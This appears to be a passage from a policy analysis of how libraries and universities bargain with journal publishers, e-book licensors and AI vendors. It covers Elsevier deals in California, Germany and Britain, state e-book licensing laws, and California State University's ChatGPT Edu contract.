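Publishers use "leakage" to mean reading away from their websites, in repositories, on academic networking sites or through piracy. Roger Schonfeld, an analyst of academic libraries, argued in The Scholarly Kitchen a week after California's break that leakage had shifted bargaining power to buyers. He had heard estimates that publishers' usage figures would be at least 60 to 70% higher if they included leakage. No publisher would put its name to these rough figures, and Schonfeld thought leakage probably made up a smaller share of reading among people whose university had a subscription.

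The argument depends on how publishers price single articles. They set the price high enough that buying articles one at a time costs more than the bundle. Suppose a bundle costs $1 million, readers want 50,000 of its new articles a year, and each article costs $30 separately. Buying them all would cost $1.5 million, so the library keeps the bundle. If readers can get 40% of them free, the remaining 30,000 cost $900,000, and cancelling becomes cheaper. The publisher sets the price per article but has much less control over the share that readers can get free.

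California's experience fits this well. Schonfeld pointed out that Elsevier would certainly have sold the university an ordinary subscription, but the university preferred to have none. The low demand for loans also suggests that leakage and readers giving up had made the bundle easier to replace than librarians expected.

The evidence on prices is more mixed. Germany's costs fell sharply. North Carolina's fell by 38%, but it bought far fewer journals. California's hardly changed. Elsevier could also afford to wait. Hiltzik reports that it made an operating profit of $1.4 billion on revenue of $3.74 billion in 2020, when it had no contract with either California or Projekt DEAL.

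Leakage is also a poor explanation for why Elsevier eventually changed its terms. DEAL's deputy spokesman credited new people in the negotiations and publishers' growing acceptance of open access. Competition probably mattered too. Downloads from Wiley's journals at DEAL's member institutions rose from 10.5 million in 2018 to 19.2 million in 2022, according to the DEAL Consortium's later contract with Wiley. Some of that growth presumably came from institutions that had not subscribed before, but Elsevier still had reason to worry about losing German readers and authors to a rival.

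### The money kept flowing

In another post for The Scholarly Kitchen later in 2019, Schonfeld questioned how libraries were using their new power. He observed that most were asking for more in their bundles instead of a lower price, which helped publishers protect their revenue. Read-and-publish agreements were the best-known example.

The later contracts largely support this. California's agreement restored a substantial part of the revenue Elsevier had lost in 2019 and gave it access to money from authors' grants. Germany's agreement is worth about €35 million a year to Elsevier, which had gone five years without a national agreement there. Critics also worry that such large contracts crowd out smaller publishers. Paying open-access fees from grants leaves less money for other uses. One professor told Ithaka S+R that a single fee would pay an undergraduate field assistant for a summer.

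But the objection leaves out readers who don't belong to a university. California's old subscription bought them nothing, whereas the new agreement lets anyone read the articles that California's authors choose to make open. New York and North Carolina concentrated on their own budgets and did much less for outside readers. California's publishing fees also stayed below the agreed maximum throughout the first four years, according to the California Digital Library's *Seventh Amendment to Elsevier Subscription Agreement* (2025), which extends the contract to the end of 2027.

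The university's ESAC entry for the extension reports a lower base cost for the libraries, fixed for two years. It also reports that the university failed to get Elsevier to accept limits on the growth of fees for individual articles, or changes to its submission system that would lead more authors to choose open access. The prices are blacked out in the published copy of the amendment, although the main price was public in 2021. Permanent rights to articles are still an optional extra. Unless the university has bought them, its researchers could lose access to the paywalled articles published during the agreement's nearly seven years, as well as new ones, if it breaks with Elsevier at the end of 2027.

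## Britain's joint negotiation with five publishers, 2025–26

California and Germany had each broken with a single publisher, but in March 2025 British universities opened talks with five at once: Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, Taylor & Francis and Sage. Jisc, which runs shared digital services for the universities and negotiates many of their software licences, including for AI tools, led the talks. The read-and-publish agreements with all five publishers were due to end on 31 December 2025, and by then Jisc had an offer from each that enough of its members would accept. However, at least eight universities had refused Elsevier's offer by early February 2026.

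### What the universities asked for

Universities were spending about £112 million a year on the five agreements, according to Jisc's public page for the negotiations, *Next generation open access*. Elsevier probably took the largest share. In 2021, Times Higher Education's *UK universities reject Elsevier deal* reported that Elsevier's British contract was worth more than £50 million a year.

The target of a 5 to 15% cut comes from press reports such as Times Higher Education's *‘Business-as-usual’ offers from publishers raise walk-away fears* (2025). In its published requirements, Jisc asks publishers to "reduce and constrain cost" but gives no percentage. A 5 to 15% cut would have saved between £5.6 million and £16.8 million a year nationally. Newcastle University, which spent about £2.5 million on the five publishers, calculated that it would save between £128,000 and £385,000.

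Jisc also wanted publishers to disclose all their fees and to stop charging by the article. A publisher that would not commit to ending per-article charges could instead meet a substantial number of other criteria on inclusiveness and transparency. In a consultation in late 2024, 87% of the 124 institutions that replied backed the approach.

### Why talk to all five at once?

Journal publishers barely compete for readers, because a doctor who needs an article from *The Lancet* can't substitute one from Wiley. They compete for library budgets, but only weakly when their contracts end in different years. Suppose a library must save £250,000 and the only contract up for renewal is worth £300,000. It has to cancel nearly all of that contract, however good its value, or wait. If all five contracts end on the same day, the library can drop whichever offers the least value for money, and each publisher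 has to worry about being dropped.

Negotiating with all five publishers at once also let Jisc judge every offer by the same requirements and use one publisher's concession to press the other four. Newcastle University's *Jisc Next Generation Open Access Strategy* (2025) quotes Jisc as expecting this to get universities "greater value" for their £112 million.

The method's weakness is that hardly any university could refuse all five publishers together, since it would lose current access to most of 11,000 journals. The believable threat was to refuse one or two, and Elsevier, which charged the most, was the most likely target.

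### Two rounds of offers

The publishers made their first offers in the summer of 2025. David Prosser, head of Research Libraries UK, complained that one or two had proposed annual price rises as if nothing had happened to university finances. Jisc asked its members to accept or reject each offer, and none of the five got enough support. According to Times Higher Education's *New offers from big five ‘still too costly’ for UK universities* (2025), members wanted only minor changes from Sage, Wiley and Taylor & Francis, but significantly better prices from Elsevier and Springer Nature.

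All five publishers then offered smaller yearly increases. After a second consultation, Jisc announced on 12 December that Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and Taylor & Francis had met the agreed thresholds for acceptance. Sage, which had missed an October deadline, followed later in December.

A joint refusal had worked before. British universities turned down an Elsevier offer in 2021, and the company returned with one that a member of the negotiating committee called "far simpler, less costly", as Times Higher Education's *UK universities near Elsevier deal after publisher drops price* reported. In both cases the universities had only rejected a proposal and had not yet had to go without the journals.

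It is hard to say how much the simultaneous talks added. Jisc says they created competitive pressure, and *UK universities strike deal with four major publishers* (Grove, 2025) quotes its claim that the offers were better than any other consortium in the world had obtained. Nobody outside the talks can check this claim without the prices.

### Did the price fall?

In *Landmark publishing agreements for UK universities*, its announcement of the five deals, Jisc promises "savings compared to historic pricing" without giving a figure. But the University of Essex refused Elsevier's offer partly because of "price increases".

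Both descriptions could be true. Suppose a university paid £100,000 under the old contract, and the new price started 5% lower but rose by 3% a year. The university would pay £95,000 in the first year and about £100,800 in the third. The national total could also fall while some universities' bills rose. These are guesses about the contract, but the revised offers still included yearly rises, so a lasting 15% cut looks unlikely, at least from Elsevier.

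The announcements leave out the total price, the percentage saved and the size of the yearly increases. Elsevier's press release of 23 February, *Elsevier and Jisc agree three-year read and publish agreement for UK institutions* (2026), gives neither a price nor the number of universities taking part. Jisc's public catalogue, *Licence agreements*, lists the new Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley contracts without prices. This is a poor result for a negotiation that demanded public disclosure of all fees, especially since Germany's consortium published what it pays Elsevier per article.

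### What changed for open publication

Like the old agreements, the new ones let authors at participating universities publish open access. They also introduce a trial in which publishers will stop charging by the article in certain journals, and will make those journals fully open access once they reach set thresholds. UKSG's *Jisc secures landmark publishing agreements for UK universities* (2025), a fuller version of Jisc's announcement, adds that no earlier agreement with any of the five had broken the link between price and the number of articles. Jisc had asked for a general move away from that link, so a trial in some journals is a modest win.

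Limits on publishing remain too. The Wiley agreement includes one fund for fully open-access journals, shared by all British institutions. In October 2026 Loughborough University (2026) warned its authors that the fund would probably run out by November and that they might have to pay their own fees until January. Wiley's hybrid journals, which publish both open and paywalled articles, were unaffected. Sharing the fund means that universities do not each have to predict their own output, but an author's chance of support depends on how much everyone else has published that year.

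One of Jisc's arguments against paying by the article has since weakened. Jisc had warned that such payments could drive unsustainable growth in the number of articles. In November 2026 it published a joint study with Elsevier which, according to Jisc's summary (Jisc, 2026), found no clear evidence that the spread of open access drives that growth. Research spending and the number of researchers seem to explain much of it. The study relied on the database of Elsevier, which has an obvious interest in the answer. The growth is still a budget problem whatever its cause, because a bill that rose with world article output, at 5.1% a year, would double in about 14 years.

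### The universities that refused

Sheffield, Surrey and York had left the previous Elsevier agreement at the start of 2025, a year before it ended. None of them took up the new offer. Essex, Kent, Sussex, Lancaster and Swansea also declined it in early 2026. The table shows the reasons five of the eight gave, and what they did about the other publishers.

| University | Reason for refusing Elsevier's terms | Other four publishers |
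|---|---|---|
| Essex | Price increases, and no commitment to a more sustainable form of open access | Renewed all four |
| Kent | To spend the money on other open-access publishing | Had not announced a decision by late January |
| Sheffield | "Financially unsustainable", during a three-year cut in library spending | Signed with all four |
| Sussex | Savings needed within the year | In January, listed a new deal with Taylor & Francis but none with Springer Nature or Sage |
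| Swansea | Savings required by the university's financial programme | Refused Springer Nature as well |

Lancaster and Surrey declined Elsevier's deal but signed with the other four publishers, according to Times Higher Education's *Another three UK universities decline new Elsevier deal* (2026). Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh accepted all five deals.

Money seems to have decided most of these cases before the talks ended. In Times Higher Education's *Three major research universities opt out of new Elsevier deal* (2026), a senior librarian at one of the universities that refused said Jisc had done well and the deal was good, but the library could not have afforded it "whatever happened in the negotiations". Management had demanded large savings months earlier, and Elsevier was the obvious place to find them. Prosser thought tight budgets were also giving libraries a chance to act on a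 long-standing dissatisfaction with commercial publishing.

Sussex gave a more unusual reason for choosing Elsevier. Fasli (2026) explains in *Changes to our Elsevier journal subscriptions* that the company's journals cover every subject, so all faculties would share the loss. She also writes that Elsevier's final offer did not meet the sector's requirements, although Jisc had announced that it passed the threshold for acceptance. The threshold appears to depend on how many universities would accept an offer, so an offer could pass and still fall short of what they had asked for.

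The count of eight universities leaving Elsevier is a minimum. Times Higher Education's *‘Silent decoupling’ under way as Elsevier talks near crunch point* (2026) reported on 6 February that another nine or ten universities were still debating which offers to accept. Prosser knew of more that had left without saying so, and expected the number leaving to reach "well into double figures, either now or in a year or so". Neither Jisc nor Elsevier appears to have published a final count since. The eight are roughly one in twenty of the country's 150 or so universities.

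### Life without the agreement

Some of the universities that refused still kept some of Elsevier's journals. Sussex consulted its faculties, kept a set of frequently used titles and negotiated the terms directly with Elsevier. Essex kept access to some years of some journals. For required reading, it links to a free copy or buys a digital one, and it directs people to a search tool and a request service for everything else.

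The librarian quoted above said that researchers at Sheffield, Surrey and York usually got articles through interlibrary loan within half an hour. This evidence is second-hand, and no university seems to have published a proper study of the effects since.

Authors at Essex can still publish in any Elsevier journal, according to the University of Essex's *Upcoming changes to read and publish agreements* (2026). In a hybrid journal they must choose the paywalled option and then put their accepted manuscript in the university's free repository. Readers elsewhere can still read the research for free, though not in the publisher's final version. Kent decided to use some of the money it saved to pay Elsevier for open publication in its journals.

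### Can a group that lets members leave still threaten to refuse?

Jisc treats each institution's right to refuse as part of the design. It told Grove that each would decide for itself and that financial pressure might force some to leave. It offered to help those universities get price quotes and negotiate individually. Elsevier responded to the refusals by saying that the "vast majority" of institutions were taking part and that a small number had stayed out because of "local financial considerations". It was dealing with those institutions individually, outside the Jisc agreement.

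An opt-in agreement is good for a university in financial trouble. A binding one would have made Kent or Swansea pay for journals they could not afford. The opt-in agreement also lets teaching-intensive universities leave read-and-publish deals. Some of them already feel that they subsidise the research-intensive ones, because they are charged for publishing they hardly do.

The group has less bargaining power when each university can decide for itself whether to accept a deal. If 100 universities each paid a publisher £400,000 a year, the publisher would receive £40 million. A 10% price cut that kept them all would leave it with £36 million. If it refused to cut the price and eight universities left, it would still receive £36.8 million and could sell those eight a smaller package, so it would do better to refuse. If the 100 could only accept or refuse together, and would really refuse,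 the publisher would have to choose between £36 million and nothing.

British universities came closest to that position in the summer of 2025, when their votes blocked all five offers for everyone. But a publisher facing such a vote needs to satisfy only enough members to pass the threshold, and then has little reason to improve its terms for the members who still can't pay.

Australian and New Zealand universities held out together for longer. University of Wollongong's *Update on Elsevier negotiations* reports that their library consortium announced it would not sign a joint agreement with Elsevier for 2026 because the two sides could not agree on price transparency, contract structure or open publication. Murdoch University's *Elsevier ScienceDirect Update* later announced a deal with no cap on open-access articles in hybrid journals, including those in the *Cell* and *Lancet* groups.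 Elsevier also promised to work towards greater transparency. Without prices, we can't tell whether the Australians got better value than the British.

Binding every member to a refusal would also be unfair, since Cambridge would lose journals that it can afford but Kent cannot. A consortium could limit that unfairness by asking members to promise, before talks begin, not to sign above a stated price, alone or together. Each member could still decline if the seller met that price. The promise would be hardest on the richest universities, which have the most to lose from a long dispute, but the threat of refusal would be weak without them.

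## E-book licences and state laws that limit what libraries may sign

A buyer's promise to refuse bad terms is more believable if the law forbids accepting them. Connecticut, Rhode Island and Washington, DC have passed such laws for library e-books. None restricts any contract yet, because each takes effect only after enough other states pass similar laws.

### Why an e-book needs a licence

Under the first-sale rule in American copyright law, the owner of a lawfully made copy of a book may lend or sell it without asking the publisher. A library that buys a novel can therefore lend it for as long as the copy lasts.

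The rule covers only the copy the library owns. Sending an e-book to a reader's phone makes a new copy, which needs the copyright holder's permission, and publishers generally license e-books to libraries instead of selling them. A publisher can therefore set whatever terms it likes or refuse to license a book, as the advocacy group Library Futures points out.

Some libraries tried to avoid licences by scanning printed books and lending each scan to one reader at a time, while keeping the printed copy out of circulation. According to *Copyright, eBooks, and the Future of Digital Lending*, this probably infringes copyright, especially since a federal appeals court ruled against the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library, in 2024. The European Union's highest court was more favourable to libraries in 2016, when it treated lending an e-book like lending a printed one. But Wyber (2026),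 in *Better Late than Never*, complains that European legislators have still not written the ruling into law.

### What a loan costs

Libraries in Rhode Island pay an average of $73 for an e-book licence and $85 for an audiobook licence, according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Assembly passes bill to help libraries provide audio books, e-books* (2026). Each licence serves one reader at a time, and most expire after one or two years or after a set number of loans, often 26. *Connecticut libraries face rising e-book costs as new law remains inactive* (Casola, 2026) reports similar prices in Connecticut, where an e-book licence is $56 to $78 and a typical printed book is about $15.

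The table shows what one loan costs at the Rhode Island average, assuming that a consumer would pay $15 for the same e-book.

| What the library buys | Price | Loans | Cost per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26-loan licence, fully used | $73 | 26 | $2.81 |
| Two-year licence, constantly on two-week loans | $73 | 52 | $1.40 |
| Two-year licence, borrowed ten times | $73 | 10 | $7.30 |
| Copy at the consumer price, lent 26 times | $15 | 26 | $0.58 |

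The 26-loan licence costs almost five times as much per loan as a copy at the consumer price, and the library keeps nothing when it expires. A two-year licence is cheaper for a book that stays popular, but demand often fades within that time. One Connecticut library director told Casola that she could not justify buying many copies of a bestseller that everybody would have read within eight months.

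Publishers can fairly answer that a library paying $73 for an e-book lends it to dozens of readers, while a consumer paying $15 buys it for one household. The library also saves the cost of shelving and repairing a printed copy.

Rhode Island's libraries had spent more than $3,400 on digital licences for *The Correspondent*, a popular 2025 novel by Virginia Evans, and about 1,500 people were still waiting for it. Buying enough licences to eventually serve them all would have cost another $2,300. That is about 31 licences at the average e-book price, so if each reader kept the book for two weeks, the last would wait nearly two years.

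Prices also vary between titles. The head of Ocean State Libraries, the consortium that runs the state's shared digital collection, told Castro (2026) that one of the year's most borrowed audiobooks cost about $1 per loan and another nearly $4. The state's public libraries spent a little over $500,000 on e-books and audiobooks in 2025 and lend about 1.5 million a year. If those figures cover the same collection, the average loan cost about 33 cents. Older titles with permanent licences probably lower the average, and the new books that people most want seem to come with the worst terms.

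Libraries are spending a growing share of their money on e-books. American libraries spent 27% of their acquisition budgets on digital content in 2024, according to PhillyVoice (2026). Many libraries in Illinois now spend almost half of their collection budgets on it, according to infoDOCKET's *Illinois Bill Would Stop Publishers From Charging Libraries More Than Public* (2026).

### The company in the middle

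A public library usually licenses e-books through a platform such as OverDrive and rarely deals with publishers directly. OverDrive stores the e-books, sells the licences and runs Libby, the app in which readers borrow them. It counted 737.6 million loans from public libraries worldwide in 2025. Publishers decide what a licence costs and when it expires, so a library can't get better terms on a bestseller by negotiating with the platform.

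The platform adds some lock-in. When Kansas's state library left OverDrive in 2011, it had to ask publishers for permission to move its e-books to another service. A library that switches today also has to teach its readers a new app.

OverDrive, which the investment firm KKR owns, has sided with publishers against the new laws. Its chief executive, Steve Potash, submitted extensive testimony on the Washington, D.C., bill, according to *OverDrive Responds to Proposed DC Library Bill* (Hershberger, 2026). Connecticut and Rhode Island defined "publisher" to include companies that license collections from several publishers, so that a publisher could not move a forbidden term into the contract of a middleman such as OverDrive.

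### Two boycotts

HarperCollins announced in February 2011 that its library e-books would expire after 26 loans, or about a year of two-week loans. Its earlier licences had no such limit. The company argued that printed books wear out too, and librarians answered that many last much longer. Some libraries stopped buying HarperCollins e-books, but the company kept the cap, and other large publishers later introduced limits too. The boycotters had few alternatives, since Macmillan and Simon & Schuster did not license e-books to libraries at the time.

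By 2019 Macmillan was selling e-books to libraries, and that year its chief executive, John Sargent, announced that from 1 November each library system could buy only one copy of a new e-book during the first eight weeks after publication. That copy cost $30 and did not expire, but the limit was the same for a system serving a million people as for a village library. After eight weeks, libraries could buy as many two-year licences as they wanted for $60 each. Sargent said that library loans had reached 45% of American readings of Macmillan's e-books, and that free borrowing was replacing sales.

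The King County Library System, which serves Seattle's suburbs, refused to buy Macmillan's new e-books, and dozens of other systems joined it. The American Library Association collected more than 200,000 signatures against the policy. Macmillan withdrew it on 17 March 2020.

It's hard to know how much the boycott contributed to Macmillan's reversal. The pandemic was closing libraries across the country that week, and a publisher that kept restricting e-books would have looked callous. The boycott had lasted four and a half months, and each library system had been free to decide whether to join, much like the British universities that later turned down Elsevier. Under the old terms that Macmillan restored, libraries' licences still expired after two years.

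Boycotts of bestsellers are also hard on readers, because new novels aren't free on their authors' websites, as some research articles are. Jennie Pu, who runs the public library in Hoboken, New Jersey, told PhillyVoice that five publishers control over 90% of the e-books and audiobooks in high demand, and that only one publisher sells any given bestseller. Buying jointly does little to give libraries other sellers to choose from.

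### Maryland orders publishers to sell

In 2021, Maryland's legislature passed a law requiring any publisher that sold e-books to consumers to license them to libraries on reasonable terms, as Axios' *Libraries enlist states in fight over ebook rules* (2021) explained. The bill was popular, and its final hearing in a Senate committee took just over a minute, according to Publishers Weekly's *Library E-book Bill Advancing in Maryland*.

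In *AAP v. Frosh*, the Association of American Publishers sued Maryland's attorney general, Brian Frosh. The judge had to decide whether the state law conflicted with the federal Copyright Act, which overrides conflicting state laws. The Act gives copyright holders the exclusive right to distribute their work, including the right to refuse a particular buyer. Once publishers had put a book on sale to the public, Maryland's law forced them into transactions that the Act let them refuse.

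Judge Deborah Boardman blocked the law in February 2022 and declared it unconstitutional that June. New York's governor had already vetoed a similar bill in December 2021 over the same concern. In May 2022, Rhode Island's Senate education committee still approved a bill modelled on Maryland's, as Publishers Weekly's *Rhode Island Advances Its Library E-book Law* reported, but the bill did not become law.

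### Telling libraries what they may sign

Supporters then drafted laws that let publishers withhold all their e-books from a state's libraries but bar them from attaching certain terms if they do sell. The eBook Study Group, a coalition of librarians and lawyers that Kyle Courtney founded, wrote a model bill based on a state's power over its own contracts and purchases.

Connecticut passed the first of these laws in May 2025, by 35 votes to 1 in the Senate and 106 to 38 in the House. Rhode Island's became law on 18 June 2026 without the governor's signature. The table compares the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Prohibiting Libraries from Agreeing to Certain Terms* (2025) with the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Commercial Law* (2026). The Rhode Island text used here predates a final round of amendment.

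| Term in a licence | Connecticut | Rhode Island |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on lending, including between libraries | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Ban on preservation copies kept from the public | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Limit on how many licences a library may buy | Forbidden on the day of public release | Forbidden from public release onwards |
| Limit on the number of loans | Forbidden if the contract also limits how long each loan lasts | Forbidden unless the publisher also offers a permanent licence at an agreed, reasonable price |
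| Expiry date | Forbidden unless the library can also choose pay-per-use or permanent access on reasonable terms | Forbidden unless the publisher also offers a permanent licence at an agreed, reasonable price |
| Price above what consumers pay | Not mentioned | Forbidden |
| Fee for each loan | Allowed | Forbidden unless the total is well below the price of buying the book |
| Secrecy about terms | Forbidden towards other Connecticut libraries | Forbidden towards other libraries |
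| Breach of readers' confidentiality | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Connecticut's act is milder than some of its supporters suggest. It sets no maximum price, and it explicitly lets publishers limit how many people read an e-book at once. A publisher could keep selling two-year licences at $73 if it also offered a permanent one at, say, $200, provided this counted as commercially reasonable. A licence for 26 loans might also be allowed if the library could decide how long each loan lasts. The act would give libraries more choice but might not save them much money.

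Rhode Island's law would put more pressure on prices. It also restricts publishers as well as libraries, because it treats a publisher's offer of a forbidden term as an unfair business practice. Libraries, borrowers and the attorney general could all sue a publisher over such an offer. This gives libraries a way to enforce the rules, but it weakens the argument that the state is merely deciding how to spend its own money.

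No court has considered that argument in an e-book case. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a state law against buying from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. It held that Wisconsin was using its purchases to regulate conduct that only the federal government could regulate. Publishers could object to a ban on their standard licence on the same grounds. Libraries could answer that Wisconsin punished companies for what they did elsewhere, whereas the e-book laws concern the contract the library is signing. Connecticut's more modest act looks easier to defend than Rhode Island's.

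### Counting states

A trigger clause keeps a law inactive until enough other states pass similar ones. Connecticut's act requires one or more other states with a combined population of at least seven million, Rhode Island's requires at least four with a combined ten million, and Washington, D.C.'s requires at least ten with fifty million. The D.C. Council wanted a stronger negotiating position without "the risks of market isolation it would encounter acting alone" (D.C. Council, 2026).

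In the 2020 census, which both states' laws use, Connecticut had 3.6 million people, Rhode Island 1.1 million, New Jersey 9.3 million and Illinois 12.8 million. Officials would still have to find each new law similar enough to count.

| Law | Needs | Has so far | With New Jersey and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 7 million people in other states | Rhode Island, 1.1 million | 23.2 million: takes effect |
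| Rhode Island | Four other states with 10 million people | Connecticut, 3.6 million | Three states, 25.7 million: one state short |
| Washington, DC | Ten states with 50 million people | Connecticut and Rhode Island, 4.7 million | Four states, 26.8 million: well short |

Either New Jersey or Illinois would be enough for Connecticut. New Jersey alone would meet Rhode Island's population target, but Rhode Island would still need more states. The District of Columbia's 690,000 residents wouldn't change whether any population target is met, but the district could be the fourth state for Rhode Island if that state's attorney general counted it as one.

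Rhode Island's wording creates another obstacle because the other states must have enacted "enforceable limitations" on contracts, and it is unclear whether a law still waiting for its own trigger qualifies. If it doesn't, Connecticut's act would have to come into force before it could count toward Rhode Island's trigger. Connecticut avoided this problem by requiring only that other states enact a similar law.

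None of the three laws was in force in late November 2026, and neither large state had enacted its bill. The Illinois House had passed its bill 99–0 in April, but the bill was waiting for a legal review in the Senate, according to Albanese (2026), in *The Queue*. It will lapse unless the Senate passes it before a new legislature takes office in January. New Jersey's bill passed the Assembly's education committee in October, and the Senate's education committee scheduled it for 30 November. New Jersey has more time because its session runs through 2027.

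Both bills are stricter than Connecticut's act. The Illinois bill lists 13 forbidden terms, including a price above what the public pays, according to Ancel Glink's *Status of the Digital Library Protection Act* (2026). It also covers consortia that act for a library, so a library could not accept a forbidden term through joint purchasing. The New Jersey bill would make violations subject to the state's consumer fraud law and would let libraries show their contracts to the legislature and the attorney general, according to BillTrack50's *NJ A4956* (2026). Neither summary mentions a trigger clause, and with about thirteen million people in Illinois and nine million in New Jersey, these states can more easily act before others do.

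### Would publishers stop selling?

The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers, warned Connecticut's legislators that publishers would probably not change their terms. Libraries would then be unable to license many new books or renew much of what they already had, according to its testimony in Connecticut Public's *CT House approves bill placing limits on library e-book contracts* (2025). Librarians replied that readers already miss out, because waits of six months are common and a licence can expire before a reader's turn comes. That complaint is fair, but it does not answer the Guild's warning, because readers who wait six months for a book are still better off than readers whose library cannot license it at all.

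Publishers repeated the threat in Rhode Island, according to a Connecticut Library Consortium statement reprinted in *After Rhode Island Victory, Connecticut Libraries Call on More States* (Price, 2026). Whether they would carry it out depends on how many states are involved and what else they would have to concede. Suppose a publisher earns $100 million a year from library licences, spread evenly across the American population, and the new terms would cut that income by a fifth wherever they applied. If they applied to Rhode Island and ten million people elsewhere, about 3% of the country, refusing to sell to those people would cost the publisher about $3.3 million a year, while accepting the terms would cost less than $700,000.

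On those numbers the publisher should accept. But if it expected libraries everywhere to demand the same terms afterwards, accepting could cost $20 million, and it would do better to refuse. At Washington's threshold of fifty million people, refusing would cost about $15 million, much closer to the cost of accepting. Connecticut and Rhode Island chose thresholds that supporters could hope to reach, but these may be too low to change a national publisher's mind.

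Publishers would lose less by refusing if readers who could not borrow a book bought it instead. The Association of American Publishers' *New Study Analyzes the Impact of Library E-Lending on Commercial Book Markets* (2026) reports that economists at the consultancy Secretariat Advisors found evidence of this. The study concludes that lower library prices would reduce consumer sales in both print and digital formats. The association and the Authors Guild commissioned it, so it deserves some caution, though free e-books very likely replace some sales.

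Librarians stress that lending can also increase sales, because a reader who discovers an author at the library may later buy the next book. They also argue that cheaper licences would leave them more money for new and lesser-known writers. This is plausible, but bestselling authors could still earn less. Authors disagree about the laws. Authors Alliance (2026), which supports wider access to books, backs the Illinois bill and argues that current licences also undermine readers' privacy.

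The two sides disagree about whether prices are rising. The publishers' study cites data showing that libraries' cost per licence has fallen, while Pu says that prices and terms "keep getting worse". Both could be right, since a licence can become cheaper by becoming shorter. Cost per loan would be a better measure, and libraries could compare it more easily if their contracts let them share the terms.

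Publishers also say the laws take away authors' right to decide how their work reaches readers. Spokespeople for their association compared Connecticut's and Rhode Island's laws to forcing a new film onto a free public streaming service without paying its creators. The comparison is wrong, because neither law requires anyone to supply a book and libraries still pay for every licence. It fits Maryland's law better, although that law also required libraries to pay.

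Publishers have at least noticed the laws. Penguin Random House, Macmillan and Sourcebooks backed a new nonprofit in 2026, the American Center for Reading and Expression, which registered lobbyists in Illinois and New Jersey. Albanese reports that librarians were angry to receive its fundraising appeal, which emphasised reading and free expression without making clear that the group was fighting e-book bills. Yet the Connecticut Library Consortium's director told Casola in May that none of the five largest publishers had come forward to negotiate.

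### A similar law for AI contracts

The existing laws cover only e-books and audiobooks, so they would not help a library buy access to a frontier model. A legislature could pass a separate law forbidding publicly funded libraries and universities to sign AI contracts that, for example, keep prices secret, ban independent checks, or prevent customers from taking their data elsewhere when they leave.

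Such a law would help an opt-in consortium most. If an AI company offered a rich university a discount in return for secrecy, the university could not accept it, and the company would gain nothing by going around the consortium. A negotiator could also truthfully say that no member was allowed to sign such terms. The copyright objection would probably be weaker than it is for e-books, because a library that pays for answers from a model running on the company's computers does not copy or lend the model.

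Competition among AI companies also means that a state could set rules on its own with less risk to readers. A novel has only one publisher, but if Anthropic refused a state's terms, libraries could ask Google or OpenAI for a model that does much of the same work. The state might therefore not need a trigger clause. Waiting for the trigger would be a serious drawback, because AI companies can replace their best models several times in eighteen months, and Connecticut's e-book law still governed no contracts that long after it passed.

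Price rules written for e-books would work badly for AI. Another e-book loan costs a publisher almost nothing, so a legislature can reasonably object to a high fee for each one. An AI company's costs rise with use, so if a law banned usage-based pricing, companies would probably set tight limits on each reader or offer a weaker model. A rule that libraries must never pay more than consumers would also be hard to apply, because a $100 monthly plan for one person is a different product from access for a whole city.

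A law that binds buyers also could not make a company sell its strongest model to the public. The company could reserve that model for selected customers, or decide that a state's libraries were too small a market to justify a special contract. The ban would also apply to libraries that would rather accept the seller's terms. A poor library system that could afford a frontier model only through a secret discount would have to choose another model or go without.

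## California State University's contract with OpenAI

In January 2025 California State University (CSU) bought ChatGPT for all its campuses in one contract, without asking companies to bid. It paid OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months, and in May 2026 it renewed for three more years at $13 million a year. EdSource, a California education news site, reported that the renewal would serve more than 470,000 students and 63,000 faculty and staff.

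CSU acted like a purchasing consortium whose members can't opt out. The chancellor's office signed for all the campuses and paid from central funds rather than campus budgets. OpenAI knew exactly how many seats it was selling.

### What the university bought

CSU's contract is for ChatGPT Edu, the version OpenAI sells to universities. The table combines the order form in CSU's 2025 agreement with the renewal terms in LAist's *CSU renews contract with OpenAI, meaning three more years of ChatGPT*.

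| Period | Seats | Price | Price per seat per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 40,000 | $1.92 million | $8.00 |
| July 2025 to June 2026 | 500,000 | $15 million | $2.50 |
| Three years from July 2026 | 675,000 | $13 million a year | $1.60 |

According to California State University's *ChatGPT Edu FAQ*, written for the first contract, users with a $2.50 seat could send ten messages every five hours to GPT-4o and unlimited messages to the smaller GPT-4o mini. The order form let CSU upgrade individual users to the standard ChatGPT Edu service for another $5.50 a month, which brought the monthly price of a seat to $8.00.

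California State University's *CSU AI FAQ* covers the renewal's price and number of users but not the message limits. This omission makes it hard to tell whether half a million people got a frontier model or mostly a cheaper one.

The first contract left out alumni and continuing-education students. Under the renewal, graduates keep their accounts for up to a year. The San José campus (SJSU) tells its staff that employees of its affiliated organisations will also get access for a small fee, but that continuing-education students still won't.

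### What it costs per person

The $13 million annual price comes to about $24 for each of the 533,000 students and staff. *CSU system renews $39M OpenAI contract* (Torres, 2026) reports that roughly 47% of them, or about 250,000 people, had activated their accounts, so CSU pays about $52 a year per activated account. The cost per regular user must be higher, since some people open an account and never come back.

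The renewal costs about 15% more per year than the first contract, which averaged $11.3 million a year, but that average includes six months in which CSU bought only 40,000 seats. Compared with the $15 million CSU paid for the following year, the annual bill fell by 13% and the price per seat by 36%. The lower seat price makes the deal look somewhat better than it is, because CSU now has 142,000 more seats than it has students and staff, although recent graduates will use some of them.

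CSU also had a cheaper option. Under the 2025 order form, OpenAI would keep the price per seat unchanged if the two sides renewed and CSU cut its seats by no more than half. CSU could have asked for 250,000 seats at $30 a year, or $7.5 million in total, about enough for everyone who had activated an account. The other 425,000 seats cost it an extra $5.5 million a year, or $13 each. They are worth the money only if more people start using them, though activations had been rising.

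### Comparing the price with UC Davis

UC Davis, which belongs to a separate university system, used to pay $240 a year for a ChatGPT Edu seat. UC Davis' *New ChatGPT Edu Agreement Offers Expanded Features, Lower Cost, New Terms* announced a cut to $144, which is six times CSU's $24, though the two figures measure different things. The new agreement also limits use. Subscribers get unlimited use of the basic models, three images and five long research queries a day, and 100 credits a week for advanced models, coding help or further images and research.

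Davis buys seats only for faculty and staff who request one and can charge it to a university account, so most of them presumably use it. CSU's $24 figure divides the cost among everyone eligible for an account, so its $52 per activated account is closer to a match for Davis's price per seat.

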